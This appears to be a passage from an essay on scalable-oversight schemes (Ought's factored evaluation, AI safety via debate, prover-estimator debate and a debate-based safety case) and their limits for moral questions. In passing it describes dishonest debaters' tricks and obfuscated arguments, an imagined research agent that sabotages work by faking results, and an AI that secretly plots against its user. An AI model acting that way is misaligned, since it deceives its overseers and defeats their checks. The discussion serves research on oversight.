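This tree has five steps. A judge given the top step saw the claim and its four sub-claims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all four were true. Other judges each saw one sub-claim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was, given the quotes. No judge saw the review or the rest of the tree. In an ordinary debate between AI systems, by contrast, the judge usually sees the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

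At least four people judged every step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their answers, and the step passed if that number exceeded a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The claim counted as true only if every step passed, so even a sound tree could fail. If each step of a sound four-step tree has an independent 90% chance of passing, the whole tree passes only 66% of the time. Ought accepted this because it cared most about not approving false claims.

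### How well the judges did

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on trees about 51 reviews. It kept the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judgements, and 24 of those had true claims. But the accuracy figures below for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the 49 trees | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
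| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

At depth 0 the judges were guessing. Their median credence was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when forced to choose between true and false, they got 20 out of 51 right. They did somewhat better with quotes or sub-claims, but someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. At depth 2 the judges still rejected more than half of the true claims.

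Ought also chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, which inflates all three results. At depth 2, accuracy was 67% with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Most combinations did poorly. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they believed what they read, including most of the false claims.

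The setting that worked best at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the judges' answers, which with seven or eight judges is very close to the lowest answer. In effect, one strongly sceptical judge was enough to reject a claim. That may be sensible for film reviews, where a sceptic has often noticed that a quote doesn't support the claim it should. But in moral philosophy, nearly every step has a sceptic. A few serious philosophers reject even the principle that "better than" is transitive, so if every sceptic had a veto, almost no claim would be accepted. Overruling them would require deciding in advance how much dissent is too much.

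The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for amplification, because the scheme depends on larger trees doing better than smaller ones, but the results don't show a significant difference. The comparison slightly favored depth 2, where a judge of the top step could see 600 characters of sub-claims and quotes, while judges at depth 1 saw at most 400 characters of quotes. Ought hoped to show eventually that trees of depth 5 could handle claims about whole collections of books. That would have been a much better test than this one, in which an expert could have explained the entire argument to one person in a minute or two.

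Ought listed other weaknesses. The same employee wrote the claim and the tree, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who said it had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. Most of these flaws should have made the task easier, so the modest scores are somewhat discouraging, though the experiment was small and Ought called it exploratory.

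### Where the errors came from

To study the mistakes, Ought fixed the percentile at 25 and the threshold at 50%. By Ought's count, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones at these settings, so they got 28 of the 49 trees right.

Judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. In the tree about the banned film, for example, all four sub-claims concern politics, China or the film's spread, and a quick reader will feel that they support the claim. But none of them states that Ebert, the reviewer, was glad to see the political statement spread. He was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but was allowed to reply only with quotes, and a review contains no sentence about what it leaves out.

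In eight of the nine cases, Ought also blamed the difficulty of single steps. Judges had to weigh shades of phrasing and decide how a rebuttal affected a quote, which is a lot of thinking for a step that was meant to be small. So a character limit had kept the steps short without making them simple. Similarly, a task like evaluating a society's time preferences isn't simple, even though it takes only a few words to write down.

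Another tree claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The expert supported this with two quotes, one of which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. Let S be the false claim, q a quote and t the full text of the review. Ought describes the problem like this:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

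The quote is good evidence for the claim until the reader knows the rest. Dancy describes this pattern, in which something that normally counts as a reason stops being one in a particular context. Longer messages would have fixed only some of these errors. In some trees, a quote of 300 characters instead of 200 would have corrected the impression, but in others the context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quote would have been enough.

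The true claims failed for a different mix of reasons. In eight of the twelve, mistakes by the experts contributed substantially, such as an ambiguous claim or a poor sub-claim. In six, the evidence was indirect. One review, for example, spends a paragraph on a decent woman's series of small humiliations, including a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that Ebert liked it. A translator judges a sentence in much the same way, and a person might judge that an act was cruel in this way too.

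Ought expected that larger trees, better training and rebuttals in the rebutter's own words would help, but acknowledged that it hadn't tried any of these. It also suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

### If the claims had been moral ones

The film experiment could score a judge because the review was a fixed text and an expert had read all of it. The claims could even involve values, as the one about gender relations does, because the question was always what Ebert had written. There would have been no such text for checking a claim that the film's stance on gender relations is *right*. Five of the twelve rejected true claims were already of doubtful truth, which suggests that experts had trouble agreeing on an answer key even for film reviews.

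The judges also had no opinion about Ebert's views beforehand, as the results at depth 0 confirmed. They would have opinions about most moral claims, and these affect how people judge arguments. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, gave people one-sentence arguments about spanking children and violence on television, each consisting of a claim followed by a reason. People rated an argument as sounder when they already believed its claim. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reported three experiments with political arguments in which prior beliefs mattered more than the quality of the argument.

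People who mark a step down because they dislike the conclusion aren't necessarily being irrational, since an implausible conclusion is some reason to doubt the argument for it. But this undermines the division of labour, in which each judge is meant to assess one step alone. If all five judges of a tree do it, the system records one shared opinion as five separate faults.

Hiding the conclusion would protect the lower steps. Christiano's pointers could also hide it from the judge of the top step by replacing it with {d}. That judge could still check whether the argument has a valid form, but could no longer notice that the sub-claims are about total welfare while the conclusion is about what is better. The judges of the Chinese film missed a similar gap even though they could read every word.

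Ought's scoring rule would also be a problem in ethics because it ignores people's direct reactions to a conclusion, which are usually part of the evidence. Ignoring them made sense in the film experiment because people knew nothing about the bare claim. Applying the rule to the three premises about huge populations, each with a credence of 0.8, would mean accepting the Repugnant Conclusion without considering the credence of 0.1 that the worker gave it.

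An experimenter could still test whether dividing a moral argument changes the outcome. The divided group's conclusion could be compared with what similar people conclude after a week with the whole argument, instead of with an expert's answer. Agreement would show that the division had preserved ordinary human judgement on that question. It would not show that the judgement was correct, but amplification uses H's considered judgement as its standard, so this is close to the test its supporters need.

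### What became of the programme

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) is a short online summary of the results. Years later, Dai left the only comment, asking whether this was the final update, since the results did not seem conclusive and the further experiments Ought had discussed had not appeared. He also asked what this implied about schemes of this kind.

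Ought ended the experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts and later helped them search and summarise scientific papers. It does not seem to have stopped for lack of money, since it announced donations of $3.8 million after publishing the results, including $900,000 from Christiano. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among "yet unproven approaches".

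Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from August 2022, gives the fullest explanation. Staff recalled that, in the early experiments, "choosing the right task felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism". They could have used essays, school examination questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the task needed to be simpler or the method didn't work. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in real use. With a product, they would at least know which tasks mattered to somebody.

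Ought did not conclude that divided reasoning fails. A supporter of amplification pointed out that Ought had deliberately picked ambitious tests, such as having people who had not read a textbook solve its hardest exercise. Success would have been impressive, and failure with a small group is only weak evidence about much larger trees. That is fair, but it also means the experiments could hardly have counted against amplification, so a reader who started out unsure about divided reasoning should probably still be unsure.

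Elicit kept the idea of dividing work and applied it to questions that are easy to divide. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Ought would ask whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. It would then ask whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention placebos, and whether a given paragraph says there was one. A small model can easily answer the last question, and a person can check the answer by reading the paragraph. The division works because scientists have agreed on what "double-blind" means. To split "Was this action unfair?" in the same way, someone would first need an agreed definition of fairness.

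Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the group's general case for working this way. Developers can train a system on outcomes, rewarding whatever turns out well, or supervise its process by checking that each step makes sense. Outcomes of policies and long-term forecasts take a long time to arrive, and a capable system might learn to fake them. Supervising the process avoids both problems, which makes it attractive for ethics, where nobody can wait and see whether Z was better than A.

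But someone has to know what a good process is. Ought's examples include engineers who expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understand its parts and the plan for deploying it, and archaeologists who date stone tools by the layer of sediment around them. Both groups rely on established methods, whereas Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no such method. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task, and it isn't clear who could write one for moral questions.

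In Ought's own sample recipe for deciding whether to take iron supplements, only the first and last steps go beyond ordinary bounded work. The others are tasks such as finding studies and checking whether they were randomised. In the first step, the person supplies the values by stating what benefits they hope for and how they will decide. In the last, they relax the question and search again if no study survives. The recipe doesn't specify how often they can do this before they are no longer asking what they wanted to know.

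### Models that take very small steps

Early experiments with models also depended on knowing how to divide the task. In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 work, a hand-written program divided the algorithmic tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of a book and then the summaries themselves. A person can check a summary of a few pages against those pages without reading the rest of the book. A few of the results were as good as summaries written by people, but many read more like lists of events than a coherent account. What holds a novel together, like Ebert's opinion of the film about the unlucky woman, is often not found in any one section.

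Getting models to divide up the questions themselves was harder. When Ought tried this in 2019, its language models reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about facts on the web.

Mathematics gave better results, because a reader can check whether each line follows from the one before. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared training a model to score solutions using feedback on the final answer with training it using feedback on every step. Feedback on every step did significantly better, even when measured by the number of correct final answers.

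*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports the most striking result on small steps. The task was the puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, which is also the number of people that twenty rounds of amplification would imitate. The system chose each move by a vote among several calls to a language model, and it finished without a mistake.

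A simplified calculation shows why voting helps so much. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong. On its own it would make about 1,049 mistakes in the full solution. Now let copies vote until one option has three votes, and assume that their errors are independent and that every wrong copy picks the same wrong move. One option must reach three votes within five, so the wrong move wins only if at least three copies out of five are wrong. The probability of that is about

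10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸

With so few errors per move, the chance of a perfect solution is about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues got a perfect run with a similarly simple rule, under which the first option to reach a set number of votes wins.

As in HCH, voting can't remove errors that all the copies share. If every copy gets the same moves wrong, at a rate of one in ten thousand, about 105 mistakes remain no matter how many copies vote. Some moves needed more than five rounds of voting, which Meyerson and colleagues thought could be a cause for concern, but the copies' errors differed enough that the right move won every time.

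This result shows that a system can combine a million small judgements without the errors piling up, so the number of steps alone need not make amplification fail. But the puzzle has properties that make this possible. The position of 20 discs fits in a line of text and contains everything relevant to the next move. A textbook rule gives the correct move in every position: alternate between moving the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. No step requires judging whether the aim of the puzzle is a good one.

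A step in a moral argument isn't certain to have any of these properties. In reflective equilibrium, the position would be everything the person believes, because any belief might bear on the next revision. The copies are likely to share their moral errors, and no rule decides which of them is right. Voting might still help, because a split among the copies would be an easily detected sign that a question is hard. The system could then pass the question back to a person, as Christiano hopes a limited system would. But voting wouldn't expose a mistake that all the copies share. Their agreement would look the same as knowledge, and the system could give the confident wrong answer that Dai fears.

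Researchers also can't assume that a system that reaches the right answers has reasoned well. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call training models to do both an open challenge. The usual method rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer. They note that this can raise accuracy while making the written reasoning worse, with false statements, missing steps or contradictions. In mathematics, developers can still use the answers because they have checked them separately, but with a moral question people can check only the reasoning.

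## Settling philosophical questions by debate

People who can't check an answer themselves can sometimes ask an opponent to attack it. Debate, a scheme closely related to amplification, turns this into a training method. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, each learning to win, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy even on questions far too hard for the judge. Like amplification, debate assumes that a large tree of smaller questions lies behind every answer, but in debate the judge sees only one path through it.

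### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One system, Alice, recommends Alaska. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

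The judge's feeling of certainty doesn't end the debate, since a judge who felt sure about Bali had forgotten about the passport. A debater who changes their answer loses. If Alice had responded to Bob's answer, Bali, by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already enough to beat her first answer, Alaska.

A full comparison of destinations would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in February. The debate leaves all this out, and the judge has to trust that the debaters would have raised it if it mattered. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the value of an opening move depends on every possible continuation. One game between two strong players still gives evidence of that value, and a novice can count the score at the end. The scheme depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show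 where this holds.

### How a weak judge can settle a large question

Their theoretical argument borrows from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Let H be the judge, treated as a fast procedure that reads some statements and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. A judge who works alone can answer only easy questions. A judge who can check a proposed solution x can settle harder ones, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. If Alice proposes x and Bob may answer with any objection y, then Alice can win when

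there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question. In words, she has an opening that survives every reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the judge can settle a wider class of questions. If the number of rounds may grow in step with the length of the question (as a polynomial, such as its square), perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time.

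Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half. She says four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half, so she splits it again and says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half again, and she says one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the 15 to 16 count, so Alice has to name the prime. She says 15, and the judge divides it by 3 and sees that it is not prime.

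Exposing a false claim about 16 numbers took four halvings. About a million numbers would take only 20, and all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which nobody could count one by one, would take 100, while the judge's work would hardly grow.

This works only because, in arithmetic, a wrong total must have at least one wrong part. Bob also has to know which part is wrong, and every path has to end in something the judge can check correctly, such as whether 15 is prime. Irving and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a coin toss, where two agents can't usefully debate whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it.

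Their one experiment satisfied this condition very well. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two agents took turns revealing pixels to convince it of different answers. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change a pixel's value. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%.

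### When there is always another reply

A debate about population ethics might go like this:

- Alice says that Z is better than A, because Addition, Equalising and Transitivity are all true.
- Bob replies that the judge finds Z clearly worse, so at least one of the three must be false.
- Alice brings up Huemer's argument that people can't imagine large numbers, and concludes that the judge's reaction to Z deserves little trust.
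- Bob points out that Addition involves 99 million extra people, so the judge's reaction to Addition deserves little trust either.
- Alice says that Addition follows from a general principle, Modal Pareto, and doesn't require anyone to imagine a crowd.
- Bob asks why the judge should trust a principle that leads to Z.

Each of these replies is reasonable and might change the judge's mind, but none settles the question the way dividing 15 by 3 would, so either side could go on. If the rules limit the number of statements, whoever speaks last has an advantage, much as the counter in the tree of Hughs could decide what he heard about Addition.

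For this reason, Dai doubts in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that any fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question. The PSPACE theorem doesn't resolve this doubt, because the number of rounds can grow with the question but is still limited before the debate starts.

His comparison with Schmidhuber's machine, which may revise its output and never signals that it has finished, makes the gap look even wider. Such a machine can work out whether any given program will eventually stop. It prints "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops, so it makes at most one edit. No ordinary computer can do this for every program. Debate of the kind Irving and colleagues describe can't either, because an ordinary computer with enough time could always work out which debater would win. Still, the comparison is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that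 philosophical questions are this hard.

A commenter on his essay gave a milder account and called philosophy "weakly verifiable argumentation". On this account, philosophers can make progress when they can predict well which arguments will hold up, but they never know for certain that an argument is good. Each round of debate adds another level of counter-arguments. The commenter thought philosophy might eventually rest on a reasonable set of axioms that people haven't yet had the computing power to find, in which case debate could work as it does for primes. If people never reach that point in practice, the best available judge might be something like a black box that estimates an argument's strength given the objections so far.

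A human judge in a moral debate is rather like that black box. Debate may still be useful, since a judge who has read the best objections will often decide better than one who hasn't. But the complexity result treats H as a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same statements. The six statements about Z are meant to change how the judge reacts to large populations, so a judge who has read them may give a different verdict on Addition the next day.

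### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even when a question has a definite answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials with human debaters and judges, mostly about physics problems such as how a ball on a string moves. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers found a remedy for most of them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.

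They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but doesn't reveal what they are. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one at every stage of the argument could find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

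Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. Checking 100 steps at random finds the false one only 10% of the time. A judge who starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step should be only about 53% confident that it is sound after all 100 steps pass.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe for defending an answer. The debater picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had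 studied, and the honest arguments didn't look very different. In two of the honest arguments, the unfinished tree already had about 20 to 30 questions, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the end of a path to favour the honest side.

They concluded that people can rely on debate only for arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They thought many important decisions would need arguments of neither kind. Experience often justifies an expert in being 90% confident, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. Dai made the same point about translators. A debater could try writing everything out, but as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, reasoning that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long in a form that humans can judge.

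Philosophers who reject the Repugnant Conclusion are in much the same position as the honest debater in the RSA example. They are confident that Z is worse than A but can't agree on which of Parfit's steps is wrong. For RSA-2048, a reliable test shows that the conclusion is false. In ethics, the only comparable test is the intuition that Z is worse, and Huemer thinks that intuition is mistaken. So a judge can't tell whether Parfit's argument has a hidden flaw or is a sound argument for an unwelcome conclusion.

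### Letting the opponent be unsure

A newer version of debate no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is. The debate proceeds like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The computer makes a random draw with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
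2. Alice declares that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a few subclaims that would together settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. The computer draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
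5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
6. In the last round, a human judges a small piece of evidence, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The reward in the last round is

a × (v − p)

where a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right", v is the human's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), and p is Bob's probability. Bob receives the opposite amount. If Bob gives a claim 0.7 and Alice says this is too high, she gains 0.7 when the human finds the claim false and loses 0.3 when the human finds it true. If such claims are true 70% of the time, she gains nothing on average.

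Now suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 0.9 chance of being true, so he can consistently say that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her average gain is again zero, so Bob beats the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

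Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable in a sense they define, her average reward is at least a fixed amount, whatever Bob does. Second, for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob, with not too much more computing power than hers, who keeps her average reward below what an honest Alice would receive. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore produce an Alice who is almost always correct. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

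The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody could do because computing those answers would take exponential time. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob. His size could also grow quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each round, because the upper bound on it contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve.

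### Whether a moral argument can be stable

The stability condition is necessary because Bob can also be dishonest. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and her conclusion needs all ten. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 0.9 probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. An honest Bob gave the same probabilities to the subclaims of the obfuscated argument.

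Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how sensitive a step is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. In their medical example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority will still do so even if somewhat fewer than a sixth of all studies turn out to be worthless. Here ρ is 4, regardless of how many studies there are.

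For an argument with true premises that are all necessary, ρ equals the number of premises. The argument for Z has three, so its ρ is 3. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With three true subclaims in every round, the form of the argument matters a great deal:

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | ρ⁵, for five rounds |
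|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims | 3 | 243 |
| Any two of the three | 1.5 | about 8 |
| Any one of the three | 1 | 1 |

Debating an argument of the first type has no advantage over searching the tree, which has 3⁵ = 243 paths. A short argument like Parfit's is still small enough to search, but its premises need support too, and philosophers usually support them with more arguments in which every premise matters.

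Several independent arguments for the same conclusion help less than one might expect. If any one of three arguments is enough, the top step has a ρ of 1. But the condition applies to every step Alice might visit, so if each argument has three necessary premises, the debate still needs a ρ of 3.

Debate may work better for some moral questions. Whether a manager treated an employee cruelly might depend on twenty small incidents, and mistakes about several of them might not change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments as a case where ρ may be small. But one fact can sometimes reverse a moral verdict, as in Armstrong's example of the passenger pigeon. If a verdict would change in any of twenty such circumstances, and none of them holds, its ρ is at least 20. Dancy's holism suggests that moral verdicts are often like this.

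Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions might use a computer to verify mathematical claims, which depend precisely on every step, and debate to handle claims based on a lot of noisy evidence. Parfit's argument fits neither kind well, since it depends on every step, as a proof does, but each step rests on an imprecise human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is natural to be suspicious of arguments that combine many imprecise subclaims so precisely. A philosopher who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion would probably share that suspicion, but many arguments against the conclusion have the same form.

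If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses on average, and developers can see from her low rewards that training hasn't worked. This offers some reassurance about Dai's main fear, a confident wrong answer, because an unstable argument for one shouldn't be rewarded. But the guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't show which individual answers are doubtful. It also defines the right answer by what the human judges would say about the smallest pieces of evidence, so a mistake about large populations that every judge shares would count as correct.

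### What experiments with judges have found

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, reviewed the experiments up to 2024 and found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Usually, the debaters could read a long story and the judge had to answer a question about it without reading it. Debate had not improved accuracy in tests where the judge had as much information as the debaters, or nearly as much.

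This is discouraging for ethics, because a judge comparing A with Z already has all the facts in a three-line table. The debaters might know more philosophy or argue better, but they have no hidden text to quote. Buhl and colleagues also note that most experiments used simple forms of debate with few levels of sub-questions. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence either way about long chains of moral argument.

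### A safety case that leaves out values

Buhl and colleagues, all of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote their paper to work out what else debate would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an imaginary AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument has four main claims:

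1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. It will go on doing so while the company uses it, because training continues.
4. The few remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

They admit that nobody could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. In their diagram, for instance, the box for evidence of the stability condition is empty.

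To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process called M, which explores every possible line of argument and counter-argument and asks a simulated human to judge the end of each one. Running M would take far too much computation. Debate is meant to give roughly the same answers as M, and M's answers have to be mostly true. M is similar to HCH, which can serve as the definition of a person's considered judgement. But Buhl and colleagues treat M as a way of finding truths that don't depend on M, so they need evidence that it works. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones, and acknowledge that the results may not generalise to questions whose answers nobody can check.

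The paper discusses several ways M could go wrong, two of which matter particularly for ethics. First, people may know some truths only through long experience and be unable to defend them step by step. The paper's example is research taste, but moral sensitivity is another plausible one. Second, a false argument could succeed by using one word in different senses in different branches. In an argument about Z, "better" might mean "contains more welfare" in one branch and "preferable, all things considered" in another. A judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Questioning saved copies of the debaters can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

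They expect getting reliable verdicts from human judges to be one of the hardest parts. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but shared biases won't. One proposed remedy is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. But in ethics, that would require agreement on which moral intuitions are biases, which is much of what Huemer and his critics disagree about.

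The proposal avoids most of these difficulties by limiting the agent's work. The permitted domain "excludes questions that involve (some notion of) value judgements", partly in the expectation that people will be less biased about technical matters. This is a sensible way to start, but the exclusion may be hard to enforce. Besides the agent that runs experiments, the plan includes a copy that advises the company's researchers and helps them prioritise research directions. Such advice usually depends on what matters most. Staff would monitor the conversations to keep them within the permitted domain, so they would have to recognise value judgements when they came up.

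Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the more general criticism that work on alignment safety cases rarely does enough of this and tends to justify a system after developers have built it. If so, such a case could miss hazards like a gradual move from technical questions to questions of value.

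### Dai's comment and the replies

Dai commented on the safety case in May 2025 and asked what the team thought of his essay on metaphilosophy, which the original debate paper had largely inspired. He worried that the system might, by accident or on purpose, push the simulated humans who judge the debates into situations unlike anything in their training or experience, either suddenly or gradually. The simulation might then stop resembling a human, or it might accurately copy a human who no longer judged well. He wrote that people deal with unfamiliar situations partly by doing philosophy, but that they do it very slowly and it may be hard for a machine learning system to learn.

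This worry applies even if the company keeps to technical questions. Debaters trained to win will look for arguments that no one has tried before, and developers won't have tested their simulated judge on those arguments, even if it agreed with real people every time in thousands of ordinary debates.

In discussing Dai's worries, participants distinguished questions whose right answer takes a great deal of effort to find from questions that people settle by weighing their intuitions against each other to discover what they want. One participant accepted that the first kind is a problem for debate, but expected the problem to show up sooner in technical subjects. A solution found there should work for any subject, so there would be no special reason to concentrate on philosophy. In another remark, a participant placed ethics and decision theory among the questions about what people want, and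 sympathized with Dai's fear that humanity could build obedient AI and still waste most of the future's value by choosing badly.

The most hopeful reply was an analogy with physics. Physicists noticed the limits of Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Decision theorists are in a similar position now. They have imaginary games in which the older theories do badly, and several new theories but no clear winner. Perhaps an AI system could also notice that its theory was failing, and hold back. On this view, holding back works only if the system can get by without the better theory, which might not be true if AI systems were competing fiercely with each other.

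Population ethics fits this pattern quite well, since philosophers know that Parfit's principles lead to trouble but have no agreed replacement. A debating system that knew this could recognise that it should hand a question about Z back to people. It would have more difficulty recognising a conflict that no philosopher has discovered yet. Before Parfit, a debate about Addition alone would probably have ended quickly, with a confident judge and an opponent who had nothing more to say.

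## Assistants that leave the philosophy to people

A debating system that noticed a contested moral question could hand it back to people, and Christiano would be content for an amplified system to do this with every such question. In the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he said that the system could admit ignorance or delegate. He also hoped there that it would be able to talk coherently with people about the danger of moral progress falling behind, and act reasonably given its limited abilities.

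If this works, Dai's dilemma is much less serious. People do the philosophy themselves and take as long as they need, while the assistant keeps them safe, informed and in control. A bounded scheme that fails at ethics does less harm when nobody relies on it for ethical answers, and nobody has to remove its limits to make it succeed.

### What the assistant is trying to do

Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he discusses an assistant that sets out to buy apples because it wrongly believes H wants them. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, there is a particular thing H wants and the assistant is trying to do it, which is false here. On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant is trying to do whatever H wants, which is true. Christiano means the second,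 so he counts this assistant as aligned.

An aligned AI can therefore make mistakes, including moral ones. Christiano leaves these mistakes out of the definition because he thinks they are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. He told Dai that if "aligned" meant "leads to good outcomes", alignment research would include the study of dangerous high-energy experiments, since an AI ignorant of the physics might cause a disaster by accident.

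Dai tried the definition on a harder case, an AI that generally works out what its user wants but fails to infer that the user objects to mindcrime (harming minds that exist only inside a computer simulation). His first thought was that such an AI is trying to do something he doesn't want. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned AI and contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. The plotting AI keeps its plot secret because it knows its user would object, so it isn't trying to do what the user wants.

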